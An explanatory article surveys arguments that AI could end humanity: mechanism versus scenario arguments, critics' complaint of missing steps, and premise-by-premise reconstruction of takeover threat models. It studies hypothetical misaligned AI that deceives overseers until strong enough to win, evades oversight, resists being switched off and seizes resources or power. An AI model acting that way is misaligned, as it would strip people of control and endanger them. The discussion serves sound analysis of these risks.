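# Arguments that AI could end humanity: general mechanisms, specific scenarios and the complaint about missing steps

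## Two kinds of argument, and the complaint about missing steps

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine, told to make as many paper clips as possible, that turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paper clip factories. Newspapers still retell the story, as Gulf News did in September 2026 in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Since 2003, philosophers, computer scientists and people inside AI companies have offered many arguments that AI could really cause such a catastrophe. A few of these arguments trace a course of events from the present to the catastrophe. Far more often, the author explains why a powerful system might have harmful aims but says little about what it would do next.

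An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. People could survive the second kind. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, describes a version that some researchers call enfeeblement, in which people gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer choose, or even understand, where they are heading. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* uses a looser wording, in which humanity is "forever unable to achieve its full potential". This also covers a future in which people might stay in charge but squander their potential.

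A misaligned AI is an AI system whose aims differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious. Bostrom's machine pursues the goal its makers gave it, but they failed to foresee what that goal would lead it to do. Journalists often use "misalignment" to describe conduct instead. Gulf News, for example, uses it for models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. Such conduct can be evidence of misaligned aims, but a system might also behave this way because it misread its instructions.

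A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence is a weaker notion, usually meaning a system about as capable as people in all areas, though news reports tend to treat the two as the same. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It does not always lead to catastrophe, because an uncontrollable system might do little damage. A person could also cause a catastrophe by using a perfectly obedient system.

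### The same conclusion, argued two ways

*The Basic Case For Doom*, an introductory essay, makes its argument in four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will have long-term goals and act to reach them, people will fail to make those goals the ones they want, and a system like that will kill everyone or do something about as bad. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a CNN story, reports a shorter version from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Soares said that if escaped AI systems have any goal that more computers would serve, do not care about people, and have no reason to keep the planet habitable, they will by default turn the world into something people cannot survive.

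*AI 2027* reaches the same conclusion through a forecast written as a story. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. In the darker of its two endings, a leading American company has handed much of its research to its AI systems, and one of them turns out to have its own goals. The company sees warning signs but continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. Superintelligent systems then sideline people and, in the Hindustan Times's summary, come to regard them as an inconvenience and exterminate them.

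Soares and *The Basic Case For Doom* give mechanism-based arguments, which reason from general properties of AI systems, or of the situation they will be in, to a kind of outcome without saying which events lead there. *AI 2027* is the basis for a scenario-based argument, which sets out a particular sequence of events ending in catastrophe. Soares's kind of argument covers many possible futures at once, and leaves out the year, the company, the means of killing and whatever people do to defend themselves. An argument from *AI 2027* fills in most of those details, but the scenario cannot give a reason to think that other futures would end badly too. If the Chinese rival turns out to be years behind, for example, events will not unfold as described, and the scenario does not show whether they would still end in catastrophe.

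The two kinds of argument overlap more than their labels suggest. In *AI 2027*, the machines kill people because people are in the way, which is the mechanism Soares describes, with dates added. A scenario can also skip steps. According to Scripps News, even the most optimistic scenario from Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has the machines taking over at some vague point.

Here, "mechanism" always means a general tendency, such as a system's reason to gather resources whatever its goal. A detailed account of each causal step is called a "path" or "scenario". This differs from medicine and the social sciences, where "mechanism" usually means the detailed account, such as exactly how a drug lowers blood pressure.

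Many arguments fall somewhere between these two, so people who work on AI risk also describe arguments as more general or more specific. At the general end, someone might claim only that AI able to transform the world may well arrive this century and that, if it does, steering it is among the best chances anyone has to improve the long-term future, without naming any danger. At the specific end, someone describes one complete threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about, and argues that it is plausible. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* is in the middle. Ngo argues that AI systems with undesirable goals could end up making the most consequential decisions, and assumes that they come out of machine learning, but does not say which of many possible takeovers to expect. It helps to know how general an argument is before attacking or defending it, because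 showing that one takeover story could not happen refutes a specific argument but may not refute Ngo's.

### September 2026

The missing-steps complaint is that an argument jumps from a dangerous AI to catastrophe without describing the events in between. Its informal name is "and then bad stuff happens". The complaint existed earlier but reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put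 the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon's case had more in it than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and said that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He explained in some detail why companies would build a dangerous system, but said almost nothing about what the system would then do. He acknowledged this in a later post, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), where he wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."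 This could mean that he had no scenario. But a scenario can also be hard to convey because any single one sounds arbitrary, and some people who worry about AI keep theirs private for fear of giving somebody ideas.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, put the complaint in its strongest form in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He granted for the sake of argument that machines are trying to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can simply unplug them. He argued that one still has to think through how motive and superintelligence together lead to the death of every human, and said he had never seen anyone from that camp do so with any sophistication. The best attempt he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he found it weak on this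 point.

He also doubted that the people giving the warnings know much about how wars work, though they seem to be imagining one. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* extended this doubt to every field from which an extinction event might come. The criticism has some force, because a machine-learning researcher's opinion is good evidence about what AI systems may be able to do but much weaker evidence about epidemics or nuclear command, where the missing steps would be.

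Other objections from the same weeks are easy to confuse with this one. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help the companies recruit. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the public has let the industry set the terms of debate. Both may be right about the industry, but neither identifies a gap in the reasoning, and someone with a financial interest in AI could still make an argument with no missing steps.

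Critics who do have a gap in mind may mean that the argument is invalid because a premise is missing, that it is untestable because nobody has described how AI would end humanity, or that it is useless for prevention because it doesn't show where to intervene. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

### Invalid: a premise is missing

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The premise "this system has aims that nobody intended" does not imply that everyone dies, because the system might be weak, its aims might be harmless, or people might stop it.

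Adding the missing claim as a premise makes the argument valid. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, analyse a valid argument with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. *The Basic Case For Doom* is also valid, because it states the deadly last step outright. Each argument then depends almost entirely on one premise, and Marcus's question becomes a fair request for reasons to believe it. Someone who makes that request should say that the premise lacks support rather than call the argument invalid.

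An argument can also lack a premise because a word changes meaning between its steps. Katja Grace raises this concern in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Proponents first give reasons to expect goal-directed AI: economic pressure favours it, training may produce it, and some theorists hold that any coherent agent will come to resemble it. They then reason that goal-directed systems with the wrong goals would try to control everything. Grace worries that "goal-directed" means something different in each step. A utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best promotes one fixed measure of value, often does have reason to seize anything that gives it leverage (though not, she notes, if it is easily satisfied or has only near-term goals). The kind of goal-directedness that businesses will pay for may be much milder. The argument therefore needs an implicit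 premise that systems purposeful enough to sell are also purposeful enough to try to control the world.

### Untestable: no path is given

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in the story that Scripps News carried that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. Otherwise, she said, they become like religious arguments. The contrasting example in the story is Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. Anyone can ask whether SpaceX has a vehicle that would make the trip, or a lander, and the answer is no.

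Khlaaf's demand makes more sense as one for intermediate claims that people can check today, like the lander. Taken literally, her test would be met by the prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years, because it can be checked in ten years. But that check would come too late to guide anyone, and if the prediction were true, nobody would be left to make it.

Once someone proposes a specific path, critics start checking whether it would work. Khlaaf observed that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, said that a design for a pathogen is a long way from a working one, and further still from one that anybody could produce and spread. These objections did not persuade Soares, who said he worries about an AI that can start from almost nothing and end up with its own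 nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes existing weapons. To a critic, this is the whole problem, because a proponent whose path is ruled out can fall back on a better one that nobody has described. Soares meant the paths only as illustrations. He thinks the outcome can be predicted without knowing the path, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. Xing called such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence handwaving, which he said was tolerable in conversation or debate but no basis for legislation.

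Three years earlier, in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked for something more formal. He was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which argued that natural selection will probably favour AIs over humans. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023), Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics have many models of such processes, and he asked why not build one. He wanted the model to account for two things. First, people will, at least early on, keep and recommend the AIs that please them, which is itself a selection pressure. Second, people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with human agents whose interests differ from their own.

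A month later he repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk, an appearance he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). He said that anyone can look at models of COVID or climate change, dislike their assumptions and check them against data, but that he could not find a single model of AI ending the world. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model'* records these remarks and a reader's attempt to build one. In the reader's simulation, alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds humans' ability to oversee them. According to the reader, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

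Cowen was warmer about a paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes. In October 2023 he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* that there was finally a model of some of these claims. Ely and Szentes imagine profit-maximising firms that use AI to produce, among other things, more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace machines that serve efficient production. If firms cannot see perfectly into their systems, the self-promoting machines make every efficient arrangement unstable, and the only stable competitive outcome pushes human consumption down to catastrophic levels. Cowen immediately listed assumptions he would change. He questioned constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for such machines to keep multiplying, and the assumption that humans can do nothing about a bad machine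 except destroy it when they detect it.

That exchange is roughly what he had asked for, and it involved no scenario. Ely and Szentes argue from a mechanism, using equations, and name no company or date. The equations make hidden premises explicit, which answers the charge of invalidity better than it answers Khlaaf's objection, because a model can be tested only by comparing it with data, and this one began as pure theory.

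Cowen stressed how radically uncertain the future of AI is, and Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accused him of going from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". The same objection applies to the complaint about missing steps in general. If nobody can describe the path, that weakens a confident prediction of doom but doesn't support a confident prediction of safety.

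### Useless: nowhere to intervene

Forlini accepted that the issue was serious and asked what anyone was supposed to do about it. Coxon's post named no project to shut down, proposed no law and gave regulators nothing specific to act on. Forlini also wanted evidence of misconduct inside the companies, such as emails, screenshots and warnings that managers ignored. Such evidence need not show a causal path to extinction, so a whistleblower could supply all of it without answering Marcus's question.

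The part about prevention is more convincing. Knowing that human activity is upsetting the climate gives people a reason to worry, but they need to know that greenhouse gases trap heat before they can tell what to cut. General arguments also invite a kind of bait and switch, in which someone persuaded by AI's importance ends up working on one technical problem that the argument never mentioned.

Still, calling these arguments "useless" is too strong. Soares's argument implies stopping before the machines can sustain themselves without people. Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. Ely and Szentes's model even identifies a particular weak point, the transparency of AI systems, without describing a scenario. But these arguments cannot help a government choose among defences further along. Xing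 pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, yet such weapons are rare because laws and policing control the supply chains. Nobody can decide whether to strengthen such a control, or judge whether it would hold against a superintelligence, without saying which step it should block.

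## Writing the argument out in full

The way to find missing steps is to reconstruct the argument, which means rewriting it as a list of premises and a conclusion, including any premises that the author needed but did not mention. For an argument that AI could end humanity, the work goes like this:

1. State the exact conclusion: what happens, by when and how probably.
2. List the premises that the author states.
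3. Add the implicit premises.
4. Label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
5. Delete each premise in turn and ask whether the conclusion survives without it.

*The Basic Case For Doom* makes a good exercise, because it is short and its author has already numbered the stated premises.

### Which conclusion?

The claim that "AI could end humanity" doesn't specify whether anyone would survive, when it would happen, or how likely it is. Some authors make more exact claims. Dung argued in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, for example through extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote this claim in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature.

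The four-step case is looser because its conclusion leaves out part of its last step. The last step is that a misaligned AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad, but the conclusion is that there is a non-trivial chance of AI killing everyone in the next few decades. The four steps give no reason to think that killing everyone is the more likely outcome. Proponents could easily fix this by concluding that there is a non-trivial chance of existential catastrophe. They would then no longer have to explain the death of every last person, which is what Gary Marcus asked for, and they should tell him that.

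A conclusion can also be conditional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that *if* anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could still accept that claim. The institute's leaders have put the chance of extinction above 90%, but they add the condition that governments do not soon intervene aggressively. That makes their number hard to compare with Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" for the next decade, which includes the possibility that governments intervene.

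### The four stated premises

In brief, the four premises are superintelligence, long-term goals, failed alignment and a deadly outcome. If any one is removed, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a superintelligence with no goals might still be deadly in the hands of a malicious person, but this argument would not show that.

Some of the supporting material is less important. The essay cites the forecast in *AI 2027* as a reason to expect superintelligence within a decade. The conclusion is about the next few decades, so superintelligence arriving ten years later than forecast would not undermine it.

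The number of premises in an argument depends partly on who reconstructs it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need only two, because their second combines agency, misalignment and killing. Dividing the argument into more premises makes it easier to see which one an objection targets. It also tends to lower the final probability if someone multiplies the probabilities of the premises together, which is a reason to do that calculation carefully but not a reason to keep the premises vague.

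Each premise can be labelled by kind, using the standard forms in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). A fact has the form "X is or was the case", a forecast "X will happen", a causal claim "X leads to Y", a definition "X counts as Y" and a value judgement "X is good or bad". The label indicates what could settle a dispute. Forecasts become easier to judge as evidence comes in, and research can test causal claims. People who disagree about a definition need to translate between their meanings, and people who disagree about values may have to negotiate.

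The first two premises are forecasts, and the second also depends on the definition of "goals". In the essay, the word means only the ability to plan over a long period for some aim, and one reader objected that this could be the system's own aim or one that people gave it. The third premise leaves a threshold unstated. Another objection to the essay is that alignment might come in degrees, like car safety, which nobody talks of solving once and for all. The argument therefore needs the premise that people will fail to align the system *well enough to survive it*.

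### Finding what the author left out

One way to find an implicit premise is to describe a world in which every stated premise is true and the conclusion is false. The argument needs a further premise that rules that world out.

Katja Grace wrote the argument out systematically in her 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts. Her outline has three parts. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems are likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes those systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it. For each gap she finds in the argument, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. She says she doesn't know how to fill the gaps, but she doesn't claim that they can't be filled.

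Grace's outline is conditional on someone building the systems, so it lacks the essay's first premise. It is stricter about goals, because the essay moves from "not the goals we want" to a system that kills, while her outline includes a separate claim that the unwanted goals are extremely bad. In one world she imagines, superintelligent systems are everywhere and training has given none of them exactly the goals their makers intended, but you could not tell from a description of a system's intentions whether they belonged to a machine or a person. People's values also differ from one another, so some distance from anyone's own values must be tolerable. The argument needs the premise that the distance will be too large, and she points out that nobody knows how large is too large.

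In another of her worlds, the systems care only about the near future. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to spend that time earning money for better chess training. Businesses rarely plan a century ahead, so they may have little reason to train systems that do.

The essay's support for misalignment is that only a tiny portion of possible goals would keep people around "if taken to their limit". This needs two further premises. One is that training does not strongly favour the harmless goals. If it did, their rarity among all possible goals would be irrelevant. The other is that the system takes its goals to the limit. Grace doubts that commercially useful systems would be maximisers, and imagines a machine, made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes, that reliably tidies a house without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied.

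Nate Soares replied briefly to Grace. He said that narrow systems which do not maximise anything can exist but won't matter, presumably because other systems will. His other main reply was to Grace's argument that a neural network can learn human values about as well as it learns human faces, and that face generators do not leave out the nose. Soares said he would be impressed when the image such a network rates *most* face-like looked human.

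Some readers thought this missed the point, because face generators produce typical faces and do not search for an extreme one. Soares's defenders said the analogy fails for exactly that reason, since a system that plans does search for whatever scores highest, so its measure of value has to stay accurate in cases far from anything in its training. Both sides are right about how these systems work. They disagree about whether future AI systems will search hard for extremes, and the essay's phrase about limits depends on the premise that they will. Separately, a system could understand human values perfectly without caring about them.

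### Inside the fourth step

The essay's last premise contains most of the steps that critics say are missing. An account of an attack on all of humanity has to cover the motive, means and opportunity that a detective would ask about. It also has to explain why resistance fails and why nobody is left or able to recover.

| Claim | Type | A world in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: the system gains more by removing people than by leaving them alone or dealing with them | Causal | Its goals are modest or short-term |
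| Means: it has, or can develop, a way to do so | Forecast | Progress still depends on slow experiments and large organisations |
| Opportunity: it gets access to what it needs | Forecast | Owners keep control of the money, machines and legal rights |
| Failure of resistance: neither people nor other AI systems stop it | Forecast | Defenders have tools nearly as good as the attacker's |
| Completeness: nobody survives, or the survivors never regain control | Causal | A terrible disaster, followed by recovery |
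| "Similarly bad": some outcomes with survivors are about as great a loss | Value | People value a diminished future much more than none |

The essay supports the motive with instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as gathering resources and disabling opponents, help with almost any goal. This shows that a system would have a reason to act against people, but not that the reason outweighs alternatives such as trade. The economic theory of comparative advantage implies that even someone better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that the theory fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other, and that people did not keep trading with horses once they had automobiles. This answers the economic argument well, but horses did not die out, and people still like them. A reader who finds the example convincing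 has some reason to ask as well whether an AI system might be slightly fond of people.

On means, Grace doubts that intelligence in a single mind brings much power. A stone-age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and from coordination among huge numbers of people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. So we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to out-invent a society.

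The institute answers by asking people to imagine superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. At that speed, a week contains about two hundred years of thought. The institute concedes that experiments would slow such a nation down, but expects it to find ways of needing fewer of them. If superintelligence means this, much of Grace's objection disappears, because the comparison is now between two societies. But the first premise then becomes much stronger, because it is now a prediction of a superintelligent nation, and the essay's evidence for it, the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-5, was about single models.

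The essay argues mostly from ignorance that AI would have the means to kill everyone. It says we have no grounds for extreme confidence that a vastly smarter being could *not* find a way. This supports "might", which is enough for the essay's conclusion of a non-trivial chance, but it doesn't support the "will" in the fourth premise.

Opportunity and resistance depend on how people and institutions behave. Grace notes that power in a modern society depends on being employed, paid, trusted and listened to, and that people may not treat AI systems this way. If owners collect the earnings, an AI system does not gain wealth by working. People will also have AI tools, so an attacking system's abilities should be compared with those of people using such tools. However, she expects AI systems to be good at coordinating, which would help an attacker. Another critic objects that competing firms will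 have hundreds of AI designs, and that competition among selfish parties can serve people quite well. One reply is that many of those systems may be copies of a few models, and that such copies would share the same hidden aims and have little reason to compete.

Completeness is easy to overlook because the argument can seem finished once it shows that an AI could cause a pandemic-sized disaster. Killing most people is not extinction, and the survivors might rebuild. A proponent who relies on "similarly bad" does not need to show extinction, but must say which other outcomes qualify. One candidate is a future in which everyone now alive survives but misaligned machines control nearly all resources. At least one prominent AI safety researcher considers that very bad, mainly because of the lost resources. Someone who mostly wants living people to stay alive and comfortable could accept every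 forecast in the table and still reject this value judgement.

### A missing stretch of time

An argument can also omit premises between its steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long, and then focuses on superintelligence. A researcher who also takes AI takeover seriously objected that this argument leaves out important steps and, with some hedging, called it invalid for that reason. The critic thinks AI systems may roughly match skilled people for several years before anything wildly superhuman exists. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already has many capable AI systems, some of which could be helping with safety research. The critic thinks three such years would make takeover about three times less likely.

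One defender asked whether the extra years would change what anyone should do, and said that guesses about that period could never deserve much confidence. The critic answered that a description can be faulty even if correcting it wouldn't change the recommendation. For example, if America might be invaded on either coast, someone arguing for a larger army should not say that the enemy will land in the east, because readers would then judge the wrong claim.

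Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the substance of the argument by comparing the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Experience with a harmless baby dragon has to carry over, at the first attempt, to an adult that could burn the city down, whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. The critic agreed that the two situations differ but said that this alone proves little, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said someone has to specify which difference would make a safety method fail.

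As one candidate, the critic suggested that a system already working against its makers may behave well until it is strong enough to win. This gives the argument a premise it had lacked, that methods which seem to work on AI systems too weak to take over will fail on systems strong enough to do so. The gradual version of the story needs that premise. It is a causal claim, and people can look for evidence about it while the systems are still weak.

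### How often people leave premises out

Koçak, Puranam and Truong measured the habit in speech. They used all but two episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, 493 in total. The podcast's guests include AI researchers and executives, who are interviewed at length. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently extracted conclusions and premises from each summary, and a third compared their work and made the final choice. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

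About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one implicit premise. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left 32.3% of their causal claims, 39.7% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements implicit. These figures cover every AI topic in the interviews, including jobs and companionship, so they do not show that arguments about extinction are unusually incomplete.

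Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for premises that could not both be true. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others had been resolved. Causal claims made up 40.1% of these roots, against the 28.6% expected from their share of all premises. Forecasts made up 25.7%, against an expected 10.7%. Factual claims made up only 19.0%, against an expected 38.6%. So the two sides mostly agree about what AI is like now and differ about what will happen and what causes what. That is a reason to put most effort into the causal premises, which speakers also leave unstated about a third of the time.

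The 76% figure depends on what counts as an unstated premise. Language models decided this on the assumption that each speaker was being coherent, and a stricter or more generous analyst would get a different figure. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that models had also written. The guests on one podcast are also not a fair sample of experts, and people talking for three hours leave out things they would put in an article.

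### Optimists skip steps too

Pessimistic conclusions in these interviews had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). The totals include premises that the models inferred, so the difference doesn't show that optimists leave more out.

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, concluded on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He argued partly that a personal AI assistant, at least as smart as the attacking AI, will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He added that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. All this could be true and his conclusion still false if one attack succeeded before the countermeasure arrived and nobody could undo the damage. This part of his case therefore needs the premise that defences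 will come in time or that failures will be recoverable. It also needs the premise that the defending assistants will be on their users' side, which raises the alignment problem again.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the pessimistic side, argued that controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The models added an implicit premise, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. He concludes that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, but the same is true of aircraft. To argue from there to catastrophe, he also needs the premise that a single uncorrected bug would be enough to cause one. He partly supplies this by saying that existential risks allow no second chance.

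Another common optimistic argument is that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. This assumes that only evolution produces such drives. Instrumental convergence would give a designed system similar reasons to protect itself, and an optimist who disputes that has to argue against it explicitly.

### Conditions outside the machine

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and AI. They report that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions that a dangerous AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres and investment. One exception was Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI capabilities would run into physical and resource limits. The papers came from a September 2024 search of Scopus and Web of Science, which returned 233 entries before the team removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject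 only in passing. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper.

The finding is right that the first of the four steps implicitly assumes that money and hardware will keep coming for as long as it takes. It also bears on opportunity and resistance, because whoever owns the data centres may be able to switch them off. But the list of neglected conditions also includes inflation, right-wing populism and the rise of the African continent, and most arguments for catastrophe do not need to address any of these.

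Bareis and colleagues judge such futures to be closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. This judgement does not follow from the omissions, because an unstated premise can still be true. Their review also gives no count to support "almost none", and it excludes the blogs and books where Grace, Soares and Yudkowsky made their arguments.

Proponents have noticed a related problem. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review existing threat models, starts from the complaint that the field has no consolidated overview of them, so researchers and policymakers may be relying on different or unexamined ones.

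Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, rejects the case more completely. In his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distracts from governing digital technology. He told Georgia Tech, his university, in an interview that computer scientists often judge the social and political implications of technology badly because they concentrate on its mechanisms. This is a fair warning about some of the premises. Computer scientists are well qualified to judge whether training produces systems that search for extremes, but they have no special authority on whether governments would notice an attack and cut the power.

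## Deciding whether the path may be left open

When an argument for catastrophe is laid out step by step, it usually includes a premise such as "a superintelligence with the wrong aims would find a way". When critics ask what that way would be, many proponents reply that they don't need to know, as Nate Soares did when he compared a superintelligence to a chess champion.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

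Researchers use the term Vingean uncertainty for being sure of the result but not of the moves that lead to it. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor once told him that nobody could write a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an explanatory article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they could not predict all its moves, but they still knew that it would steer towards a win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and surer that it will win.

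A forecast of how a game ends does not have to come from forecasts of its moves. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you estimate how likely it is to make each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your estimates. You have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed.

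This partly answers Eric Xing, who called appeals to an unfathomable intelligence handwaving. The chess defence depends on knowing what the player is trying to do, so the intelligence can't be entirely unfathomable. The defence also doesn't apply to very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where a careful ten-year-old can hold any opponent to a draw, however intelligent.

### A motive that fits many goals

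Unlike with Deep Blue, nobody knows what a future misaligned AI would be trying to do, so proponents need a substitute for the known goal. They usually use instrumental convergence, the idea that the same steps help with so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably take them. For example, a machine built to cure diseases and a machine built to count blades of grass would both do worse if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to stay in operation. Besides this and gathering resources, the standard examples are improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged.

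The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims that often go under this one name:

- *Goal realisation*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

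Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So goal realisation does not imply goal pursuit. Goal pursuit doesn't imply catastrophic goal pursuit either, since most people want to be paid but hardly any want to rule the world. An argument that AI could end humanity needs the catastrophic claim, but proponents often give reasons only for goal realisation.

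People usually fill this gap by saying that a misaligned system would not have Thorstad's scruples. He replies that this depends on how misaligned it is. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only if the system cares far too little about human disempowerment, or values something else so much that it outweighs everything lost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's best-known illustration is of the second kind. In it, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an order. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do, since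 a system could understand what people mean without caring about it.

Philosophers have also tried to work out how much convergence follows from decision theory alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that rationality biases even agents with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping those desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues instead that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that convergence may stop short of humanity's destruction. They compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not always wipe out rival states, perhaps because they place some modest value on the people living in them.

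The most useful result for anyone who wants to leave the path open comes from Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concluded that the claim may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, convergence gives a strong reason to expect a takeover attempt only from a system that could already succeed at one. A proponent therefore has to support the premise that AI would have the means to take over before relying on the premise that it would have a motive.

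### What the chess forecast relies on

Several features of chess make it safe to forecast that Deep Blue will win. The goal is fixed and known, and one player's win is the other's loss. The rules limit what either side can do, and both sides start with the same pieces. Chess players have also kept ratings for decades, so anyone can look up how often a player with a given rating advantage wins.

For an AI system acting in the physical world, instrumental convergence partly substitutes for the fixed goal. It suggests what the system will probably pursue, but doesn't guarantee that its interests directly oppose people's. Proponents can still forecast a conflict if they argue that the system wants nearly everything, but Katja Grace doubted that premise about maximising.

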